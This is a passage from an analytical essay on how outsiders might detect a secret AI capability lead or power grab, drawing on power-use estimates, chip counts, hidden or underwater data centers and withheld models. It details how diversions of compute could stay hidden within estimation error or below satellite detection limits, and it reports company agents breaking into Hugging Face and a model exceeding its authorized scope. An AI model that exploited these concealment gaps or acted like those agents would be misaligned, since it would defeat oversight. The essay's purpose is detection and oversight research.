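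Finding the pattern doesn't prove much either, unless the owner has said that the site does no training. AI companies openly train models all the time. The simulation also assumes that one dominant run draws 90% of the power used for AI work. It treats eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, each drawing a little over 1%, as normal background. A short fine-tuning job that planted a secret loyalty would look like part of that background.

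### Why secret inference looks like customer service

Training may not be the main thing to look for, since plotters who want a capability lead would mostly need inference.

A chip handling a request uses a lot of power while it reads the prompt and less while it generates the answer piece by piece, and then it is idle until the next request. *From Servers to Sites* models the power consumption of whole data centers from these phases. The phases would be the same whether an agent was writing software for a bank or for a plotter, so an outsider can't tell from power readings who is giving the orders.

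Hourly readings of a data center's electricity use might hint at a plot, but they would be weak evidence. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a one-megawatt data center serving customers, based on request patterns published by Microsoft. Demand rose after nine in the morning, fell after ten at night, and was lower at weekends. Covert AI agents could work through the night, which would keep consumption high when it used to fall. Ordinary use can also flatten the daily pattern. In the simulation, the pattern had largely disappeared by the time the computers were 80% busy, because there was little room left for peaks. Customers in other time zones, or companies that process large batches of documents overnight, would have the same effect.

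The difference between training and inference may also shrink, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that oversight may not be able to rely on it. In some newer training methods, the model attempts many problems and the developer trains it on the successful attempts, so a large part of training consists of running the model, as inference does.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that it would probably be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power consumption if a well-resourced state wanted to hide it. Inspectors might be able to if they had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the power pattern of each kind of work on the actual machines. The simulations by Kimpson and colleagues give more reason for optimism about detecting large training runs, but they don't help with detecting illicit inference,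 because inference is the innocent activity in their setup.

### Drawing up a compute balance

The other approach ignores patterns and compares totals. An outsider could estimate a company's computing capacity and subtract every use that has an explanation:

unexplained computing = capacity × share in use − customer use − declared research and training

A large remainder would be suspicious. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* suggested this calculation but also doubted it, and each term has its own problems.

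**Capacity.** The 80% range around Epoch AI's power estimates runs from 71% to 140%, and there is further uncertainty because the amount of computing also depends on settings that outsiders can't see. Meta's GB200 chips, for example, can draw up to 1,200 watts each. When Meta planned the data center, its engineers calculated that limiting each chip to 960 watts would let the same power supply support 86,000 chips instead of 74,000, and that the whole cluster would do about 11% more work.

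Epoch AI's figure for the share of capacity in use at large AI data centers is 60% to 80%. Load factors in the Harvard-led study range from 48% to 70%, but they cover a broader class of data centers. Both ranges span at least 20 percentage points, as much as a diversion of a fifth of capacity.

**Customer use.** An outsider can estimate how much computing customers use by multiplying the number of users by the prompts each one sends and the computing each prompt takes. The computing per prompt is the hardest number to get. In a simulation by Vercellino and colleagues, a one-megawatt site running Llama-3 70B at 60% utilization completed about 900 million prompts a day. At that rate, Google's three buildings in Omaha, which have an estimated 237 megawatts of IT power, could answer more than 200 billion prompts a day, or about 26 for every person on Earth.

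That is implausible for a single site. Commercial models probably need far more computing per request than this benchmark, because they are larger, reason for longer and produce longer answers. Some of the chips in Omaha may also be training models or doing work unrelated to chatbots. Without knowing how much each of these contributes, an outsider can't tell whether the site is running a secret project or just a product that needs a lot of computing.

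Without user data, outsiders could estimate how many tokens a company sells by dividing its revenue by its price per token, the small unit of text in which developers charge for their models. But subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they use the models, and large customers often negotiate discounts. Outsiders would also have to estimate how much computing each token takes. According to the essay, a company far ahead of its rivals could probably serve customers with small, cheap models that match everyone else's best. If those models took a third of the computing that outsiders assumed, outsiders would attribute three times as much computing to customers as they really used, and would underestimate how much was left for other purposes. A fall in the cost per answer is not suspicious in itself, because companies have commercial reasons to make their models cheaper to run.

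Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing between customers, experiments and training, so outsiders have to rely on what the company discloses or guess. A secret research project would be hardest to separate from legitimate work within the computing declared for research and training, because both are AI research.

### How large a diversion could stay hidden

Error in estimating capacity is enough by itself to hide a large diversion. Suppose two companies each have 100 units of computing in use. One uses all 100 for customers and declared research. The other uses 80 for those purposes and has diverted 20 to a secret project. Suppose also that outsiders know exactly how much each company uses for customers and declared research combined, and have to estimate only its capacity.

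| | No diversion | A fifth diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in use | 100 | 100 |
| Customers and declared research | 100 | 80 |
| True remainder | 0 | 20 |
| Remainder if the capacity estimate is between 71% and 140% of the truth | −29 to 40 | −9 to 60 |
| Remainder with the older range of 66% to 150% | −34 to 50 | −14 to 70 |

Even with the narrower range, any calculated remainder between −9 and 40 could come from either company. That includes both zero and 20, the two true values.

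This evidence is weak, as a rough calculation shows. If errors in the capacity estimate follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and outsiders raise the alarm whenever the estimate exceeds the explained uses by a factor of 1.4, one honest company in ten would trigger a false alarm. The company that had diverted a fifth of its capacity would have about a one in three chance of triggering it, which gives a likelihood ratio of a little over 3. If the threshold is set to keep false alarms at one in ten, the probability of catching the diversion falls to about 28% with the older range, and to about 25% if the capacity estimate and the figure for explained uses are each accurate only to within a factor of 1.4.

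A company with many data centers should be easier to assess, because overestimates at some sites would cancel underestimates at others. If a company had nine equally large sites and the errors were unrelated, the same test would catch a diversion of a fifth about nine times out of ten. In practice many errors are related, because researchers use the same cooling model and similar assumptions about chip purchases for every site. One wrong assumption therefore moves all the estimates in the same direction. Researchers also don't know about every site, and any site missing from a company's total makes the company's unexplained remainder look smaller.

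*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an official form of the same calculation, called compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, for example by rerunning some of the recorded jobs in a data center that both sides trust. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

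This would remove most of the guesswork, but the owner has to agree to it. It is also designed to rule out large training runs, which take an enormous number of chip-hours. An inspector might accept one percent of chip-hours going unexplained because that is too little for such a run, but at the largest companies it could be enough for a secret group of AI researchers.

### Why a change is easier to detect than a level

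An outsider who can't tell how much computing a site uses may still be able to tell that it uses more than it did last month. Many errors stay the same over time, so they cancel in a comparison. If a meter always reads 10% too high and a site's consumption rises from 100 to 120 megawatts, the readings rise from 110 to 132, which is the same 20% increase. Errors in assumptions about fans and chips also cancel, as long as nobody replaces the equipment.

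Power use could rise substantially if plotters put idle chips to work. The computers that Vercellino and colleagues tested drew about 420 watts when idle and nearly seven times as much under a steady stream of prompts. When they raised the utilization of their simulated inference site from 60% to 80%, which put another fifth of the computers to work, its average consumption rose by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.66 megawatts. That increase would be hard to overlook on a monthly electricity bill, whereas a compute balance would probably miss a diversion of the same size.

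A single reading could mislead because consumption at the simulated site varied from minute to minute, with a standard deviation of 0.15 megawatts at 60% utilization, slightly more than the increase. Monthly averages would remove most of that variation but not the effect of the weather. At Meta's data center, the power used for cooling rose in summer and for short periods exceeded what the planners had expected. Comparing August with the previous August would therefore be safer than comparing it with April.

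Even a clear increase in electricity use can have many innocent causes, such as a successful product, a new training run or another tenant in the building. But outsiders can see when it began. If a site has used a quarter more electricity since March, they can ask the company what began in March and compare the answer with its product launches and published research. A company with nothing to hide will usually have an answer that someone can check.

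Only the data center's operator, the utility and perhaps the grid operator now have power readings good enough for this. Journalists and researchers would have to rely on repeated satellite images of heat or vapor, and nobody has yet shown how precisely these track a site's power consumption. If the plotters took chips from paying customers instead of using idle ones, even the utility's meter might show no change, because a chip running a model draws about as much power for one user as for another. But the customers might notice slower answers or tighter usage limits.

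## Could purchases, permits and chip counts reveal a hidden site?

Plotters who take chips from paying customers risk complaints, and those who share a data center with the rest of the company risk questions from colleagues. A hidden site avoids both problems, but somebody still has to buy, power and cool its chips. The suppliers and officials involved keep records, so outsiders can look for missing chips even if they don't know where the site is.

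### Counting chips from the factory

Chip accounting compares the number of AI chips produced with the number that known owners hold:

unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips traced to known owners

Outsiders can attempt this because so few firms can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast stacked memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A plotter could not avoid relying on these firms by building a secret chip factory, because it would be far larger and easier to find than a hidden data center.

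In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory apply the method to figures from Epoch AI. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper gives these figures as numbers of chips, but Epoch AI normally counts in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical devices is probably different.

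Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the untraced 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very loose, because a million H100s would need about six times the estimated IT power of Google's Omaha site. The limit also doesn't cover plotters who are already among the known owners.

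The totals are uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates of China's AI computing. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, yet the article claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. Taken literally, that means anywhere from 280,000 to 28 million, and the upper figure exceeds the whole world's stock in the count above. One reason for the uncertainty is that nobody knows how much computing Chinese users rent abroad. The 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten cite is less than half of ChinaTalk's figure, so the choice of estimate alone could change the total by more than a million H100-equivalents.

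### Knowing the owner without knowing the location

A sales record shows who bought a chip but not where the buyer runs it. Outsiders know the owners of many more chips than they can locate. Epoch AI's database of data centers covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing.

Suppose a company has bought a million chips and outsiders have found data centers that hold 600,000 of them. The other 400,000 could be in older buildings, rented space or a warehouse until a data center has power for them. They could also be in a hidden site, but every large AI company would have a gap like this in an ordinary year, so it barely raises the probability of a plot.

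The recorded owner may also no longer have the chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled there by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000. If the median is right, the public evidence covered less than half of the total, even though American authorities had the legal power and a strong motive to investigate.

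Epoch AI describes one company, Megaspeed, that held fewer chips than it had imported. In another case, servers made by the American manufacturer Supermicro passed through an intermediary. In both cases, a simple count of sales would have attributed the chips to a legitimate buyer. The cases are also weaker evidence than they seem that outsiders could detect hidden chips, because prosecutors can demand documents and an indictment can depend on a leak from an informant.

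Investigators can trace some restricted chips from records alone. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were hidden inside multimillion-dollar contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

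The investigation showed how particular chips moved, but it covered very few of those smuggled. The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each, and at that price the 50 shipments would contain roughly 450 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled. A plotter could acquire 10,000 chips, more than 20 times that number, without appearing in these records.

Of the eight proposals for an international AI treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven would try to prevent such losses by registering chip locations from the start. Only two of the eight, one of them *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), include measures for detecting illegal chip trade.

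### Permits and equipment orders

Within a country, the most useful documents are usually local. A large data center needs building permits and a grid connection, and often an air permit if it burns fuel in turbines or many backup generators. Its owner also has to order transformers and cooling equipment. Buyers may order large transformers and gas turbines years ahead, so a manufacturer can learn of a project before anyone clears the land.

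The manufacturer's order book is private, though, and outsiders could infer little about the equipment's purpose, because factories and hospitals need transformers and chillers too. A rival AI company might notice that someone else has reserved the turbines it wanted, but it would probably conclude that a competitor is expanding.

Permits are more useful to the public because they contain technical details, such as the cooling capacity at Omaha. But someone normally has to suspect a site before they can look up its permits. Epoch AI, for example, finds data centers by other means and then turns to their permits. Finding an unknown site from permits alone would mean searching the files of thousands of local authorities.

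The air permit for a data center's power plant may be filed in a different state from the data center. 404 Media reports that xAI powers its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis with gas turbines it installed across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Anyone who searched only Tennessee's air permits would have missed the power plant. Satellite images made the connection obvious in this case because both the data center and the turbines were enormous.

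The name on an application may also be unfamiliar, because developers often buy land and apply for permits through subsidiaries with unrelated names. They also often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, since landowners would raise the price if they knew a trillion-dollar company was interested. An anonymous company behind a data center is therefore normal business practice. The anonymity matters more if it continues after construction, when the owner no longer has land to buy and would usually want customers to know about the site.

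How early these records can reveal a site depends on when they become public. A permit application can precede construction, while trade and procurement records cover purchases already made. C4ADS published its findings in September 2026, seven to 14 months after the university purchases it identified. The diverted shipments dated from 2023 to 2025, so that delay was at least eight months and may have been more than three years.

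Customs records that reach investigators a year late may still be useful if the plotter has to build a large data center from scratch, which can take more than two years. But a plotter who installs chips in an existing building could have them running long before investigators see the records.

### Where detection breaks down

Smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, which they take to be about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

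Cooling explains much of the difference. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI data center could fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A one-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a supermarket or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt site fits inside a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

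| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Similar sites and electricity loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Up to 30,000 data centers worldwide, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Common air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide, plus millions of American businesses |

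The data center counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim. They gave their range for sites above 10 megawatts a 70% chance of containing the true number, and thought the range was probably too low. Even at that size, electricity use alone would not reveal an AI data center, because cryptocurrency mines can be as large and also run day and night. The United States has 137 known mines, with an average estimated capacity of 75 megawatts.

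Combining satellite images with electricity records would narrow the search. If the utility shared its records, a building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much electricity as a paper mill would deserve attention.

Very little evidence supports the 10-megawatt limit. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one test, in which Clymer's image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it can't show where in that range detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those described in public.

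As chips become more efficient, a site can also fit more computing under the same power limit. Ten megawatts would support about 7,000 H100s, or about 14,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were as efficient as those estimated for Google's newest Omaha building. By the rough comparison with the human brain, 10,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of between 100 and a million people, so a site near the limit of satellite detection might still be large enough to matter.

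### What concealment changes

All these estimates describe data centers whose owners are not trying to hide them. For owners who are, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the larger size to be difficult to conceal. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain. Nobody has tested it by asking investigators to find deliberately hidden AI data centers.

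Concealment affects some detection methods more than others. A state can close its airspace to survey planes, but it can't keep foreign satellites from passing overhead. Intercepting internet traffic would reveal little about a training run, because the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the building. Instruments that pick up vibration from fans and compressors can work even on underground sites, but only from nearby, so they help confirm a suspicion about a particular place and are of little use for searching a country.

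An underwater data center is an extreme case of a hidden site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines it in detail. Small ones already exist: Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kilowatts, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial modules off Hainan. Training a leading model with 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 capsules, each more powerful than any underwater module with independently verified performance.

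Once such a site was running, satellites would probably miss it. Visible light and radar don't reach 35 meters down. The heat has to rise through moving water, and Teague and colleagues estimate how much warming would remain:

temperature rise = waste heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

A 150-megawatt site in nearly still water would warm the water by an estimated 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when only the top ten meters mix. A satellite could detect that. Coastal currents are usually much faster and would dilute the heat until the warming was smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C.

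Sound would be slightly more useful. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and an underwater microphone might detect a site of this size from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms make the same hum, so investigators would still need sonar images of the seabed to identify the source.

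The best chance of detection comes during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables of the necessary size. They carry transponders that report their positions, and radar satellites can find ships that have switched theirs off. The capsules would also have to come from a shipyard able to build large pressure vessels, and satellites can watch those yards. But a cable-laying job would not stand out if it happened before anyone was looking or resembled ordinary commercial work.

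Maintenance would give outsiders more chances to detect an underwater site. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians on land can replace a cable or clean a connector, but an underwater operator would need a large reserve of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship, which outsiders could see. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites much less likely than underground ones or data centers disguised as ordinary industrial buildings. A disguised building might be easier to detect than an underwater site once it is running, but its construction attracts far less attention than a fleet of specialized ships.

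### How much a state could hide from a treaty partner

The most specific estimate of a hidden project's size comes from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The scenario, which is a recommendation, not a prediction, has the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers. The supplement estimates that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing out of the agreement (an 80% range) if it started a competent diversion effort one year before the agreement. This assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan well and gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation.

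Those percentages of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count would be between about 20,000 and 280,000. The scenario assumes a stock of about 200 million in early 2029, so the same percentages would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Even the lower figure is roughly the estimated capacity of the entire Omaha site. For its story, the group assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

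Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains the confidence by saying that most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and that the treaty's inspectors would trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. It estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The public count does much worse, leaving about 5% unaccounted for after further tracing, but journalists lack the records and rights of access that inspectors would have.

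The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The estimate also concerns unambiguous evidence. American analysts might strongly suspect a particular building long before they could prove anything, and whether that led to exposure would depend on how much proof their government required before acting.

### Why company insiders are a different problem

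If a treaty requires both sides to register their chips and declare all their data centers, an undeclared data center is a violation whatever it is used for, so inspectors don't need to prove that anyone there is planning to seize power. Without a treaty, a company's unannounced data center may just be a commercial secret. Finding it would give outsiders a reason to ask questions, but they would still have to find out what it is for.

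A state also has more ways to hide. It can classify permits, tell a utility to keep quiet, control its own customs service and close its airspace. Plotters in a company depend on suppliers, banks and local officials they don't control, and a neighbor can hire a plane to look at the site, as observers did in Memphis. Company insiders who tried to build a large secret data center from scratch would probably be easier to catch than a government.

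Company insiders have much less reason to acquire chips secretly, because they can divert chips that their company already owns and that are among the 15.7 million Epoch AI has traced. The AI Futures estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% is therefore not an upper limit on how many chips such a group could control. Insiders who controlled a tenth of a company's million chips would have 100,000 without adding to the number of unaccounted chips worldwide.

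Plotters in a government could use chips that the state or its contractors had bought openly, for defense or research, and keep the building's purpose classified. A chip count would then identify the correct owner, and a satellite image might show the correct location, but neither would reveal whether the officials running the project were acting for the government or for themselves.

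## What do changes in access to AI models reveal?

Insiders who divert their company's chips may slow or limit customers' service. If they also keep the strongest model for themselves, the public receives it late or never. Customers and rival companies can look for both effects. But AI companies repeatedly withheld models in 2026 and gave ordinary reasons for doing so.

### What customers and rivals can measure

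The gap between finishing a model and releasing it is hard to measure because outsiders usually know only the release date. A customer can estimate when the developer stopped collecting training data by finding the latest events a new model can describe accurately. Training ends later than that, so counting from this date overstates the gap.

It also works only on models that customers can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent models that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had finished but not released. The article takes their dates from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic finished training the oldest in July 2026, so outside tests could not have found it for at least the three months before METR published its report on November 5.

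Withdrawals are easier to spot, because customers notice at once when they lose access. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, researchers found a way around the safety filters and the US government imposed export controls. *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* (news.at) reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A plotter who withdrew a model to keep it for private use would cause the same interruption, but in the June case outsiders could check the explanation against a government order.

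A developer can also weaken a model for some requests without withdrawing it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* reports that Anthropic did this to Fable 5 for requests about developing leading language models, including the design of AI chips. Anthropic described the practice in the model's documentation but didn't tell users when it applied to them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, someone would need to send about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of triggering the restriction at least once. Rival AI companies would run into it much sooner, but they are also the outsiders best able to judge how much a model could speed up AI research, and they were getting the weaker answers.

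To detect slower service, a customer can send the same prompts every hour for months and record how long the answers take. The effect of a diversion depends mostly on how many chips were idle beforehand. In a simple queueing model, where requests arrive at random at many identical computers,

average response time = processing time ÷ (1 − share of time the computers are busy)

If plotters take a fifth of the computers, the rest have to do the same total work, so they are busy 1.25 times as much of the time.

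| Busy before the diversion | Busy afterwards | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 1.3 times as long |
| 60% | 75% | 1.6 times as long |
| 70% | 87.5% | 2.4 times as long |
| 80% | 100% | Grows without limit |

Real services spread requests across their computers, so delays stay short until nearly all the chips are busy and then rise quickly. A company would probably tighten its usage limits before delays rose, and customers would notice the tighter limits too.

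However, a popular new product can affect access in the same way as a diversion of computing power, and a more efficient model can hide such a diversion. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, costs about 20% less than its predecessor and produces output up to 30% faster, according to company figures in The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. If the computing needed for each answer also fell by a fifth, Anthropic could have removed a fifth of the chips serving that model without making customers wait longer.

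Outsiders can also compare improvements in a company's public models with the growth of its data centers. If capacity doubles but new models hardly improve, the company may be using the extra chips for something else. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models. Progress may therefore appear to plateau only because the tests have become too easy.

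A company that secretly speeds up its research but keeps its usual release schedule may give itself away differently. The author's reply to a reader of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* points out that progress will then look more abrupt from outside. At twice the pace, each release would be twice as large a jump.

Outsiders could see very little of such an acceleration at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's scores on a combined index of AI tests had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace was unchanged except for one jump, at Claude Mythos. That argument fails once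 the unreleased models are included. The acceleration itself is uncertain, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and METR warned that it could exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Anthropic's public models did not stagnate while the company had other models that nobody outside it could use. In a November ranking by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis, which news.at cites, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points, ahead of Google's best model at 60 and OpenAI's at 57.

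### Models withheld in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic gave access only to its own staff, a few customers and companies in a program called Project Glasswing, such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase. The program let these companies use the model to repair their software before similar models spread. Outsiders could partly check this safety reason for the restriction, because Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a later post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model was held back from February to June. A good safety reason doesn't rule out a second motive, and whatever the motive, only a small group had access during those four months.

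Customers can detect limits on the models they use, but those limits don't reveal what a developer's own staff are doing with the unrestricted version. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so customers can find the boundary by testing it. Anthropic sells its latest model in a similar way. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable sends risky requests to older, weaker models, and only vetted organizations can use Mythos without those filters.

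OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Outsiders could not repeat those tests because they had no copy of the model. Customers who hadn't heard of the planned release would have noticed nothing unusual, since GPT-6 Astra had only begun to reach them in September.

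In October, OpenAI itself drew attention to an unreleased model by publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts that the model had written (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, The Next Web, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician also used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

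When a developer publishes such proofs, outsiders can give the same problems to public models. If those models fail, the developer may have a stronger model, or it may have used far more computing power. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Either way, the test would reveal an advantage over the public, but plotters who wanted to hide that advantage would have no reason to publish the proofs.

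An accident can also expose an unreleased model to outsiders. Mills attributes the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company's own agents broke in during a test. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

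Withholding has become more common in newer cases. Mills reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. This information was leaked by more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Without the leak, outsiders would have had only the mathematics, the security incidents and whatever the companies chose to announce. Six days later, Amodei announced further precautions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one of them.

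These reasons may all be true, but companies now have them so often that an outsider can infer little from withholding. If nine in ten honest companies with a leading model withhold something in a given year, withholding would raise the odds of a plot by only 11%, even if every plotter did it. It will be even weaker evidence if the industry decides to keep its best models for internal use, because a plotter's most suspicious behavior would then be standard practice.

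Announced pauses are no easier to check. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company's next model will start pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at least six weeks later than planned, with no change for users of current models. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Detailed power readings might show whether such a pause took place, but only if someone shared them and no other training was running at the same sites.

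The best public evidence for Anthropic's delay is the prospectus for its stock market listing, which mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement in the prospectus could expose the company to legal action.

### What it costs to hold back a model

There is good reason to think that withholding a model for a long time should attract attention anyway. AI companies need revenue to pay for their data centers, and investors want user numbers to grow. A popular product also helps with hiring. Every month that a company keeps its best model off the market, its rivals get closer to matching it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. This is the company's own account, but the mechanism is plausible. If a plotter accepted such losses without giving a convincing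 reason, investors would probably start asking questions.

But the company could keep its revenue by selling small, cheap models, which also need less security. Anthropic already recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, even though that model scored six points below Fable 5.2 in the November ranking. If most customers are content with the second-best public model, they won't miss a better one that was never released.

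One reader of the essay on secret intelligence explosions thought that slightly weaker AI was often cheap, freely available and good enough. That would help explain why customers don't insist on the best, but a company selling only weaker models would also face more competitors and lower prices. To keep its revenue, it would have to stay roughly level with its rivals' public models. A company with a large secret lead could do that easily, but one only slightly ahead would have to give up much of its advantage.

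Commercial pressure would therefore expose a company that stopped releasing good models altogether, but probably not one that released just enough to stay competitive. It also takes time to work, so it might come too late if the decisive acceleration lasts only a few months, a possibility the essay considers. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months.

### What developers must disclose about internal use

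Outsiders would have to guess less if developers had to report which models they use internally. Fist, Khan and colleagues conclude in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the vast majority of information about automated AI research falls under no disclosure requirement. The laws that do cover internal use mostly require developers to report to officials rather than the public.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

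It also defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A summary could therefore satisfy the law without mentioning which executives control a model. Even the published framework may not accurately describe what a company does. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and also kept its own safety policy.

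New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but a secret project that ran as its owners intended might never have an incident to report.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model crossing 10²⁵ training operations. The notice could be an early sign of a new model, but the duty falls on companies that put models on the EU market, and the act exempts research and development before a model is put on the market. A model that a company never meant to sell would probably not have to be reported.

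Two bills before the US Congress would go further, as Fist and colleagues describe them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially accelerate AI research. If the second bill became law, officials might learn of a capability lead before the public did. That would count as exposure only if the officials could act on it, and if the head of state were behind the plot, some of them might be the wrong people to tell.

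### What developers publish voluntarily

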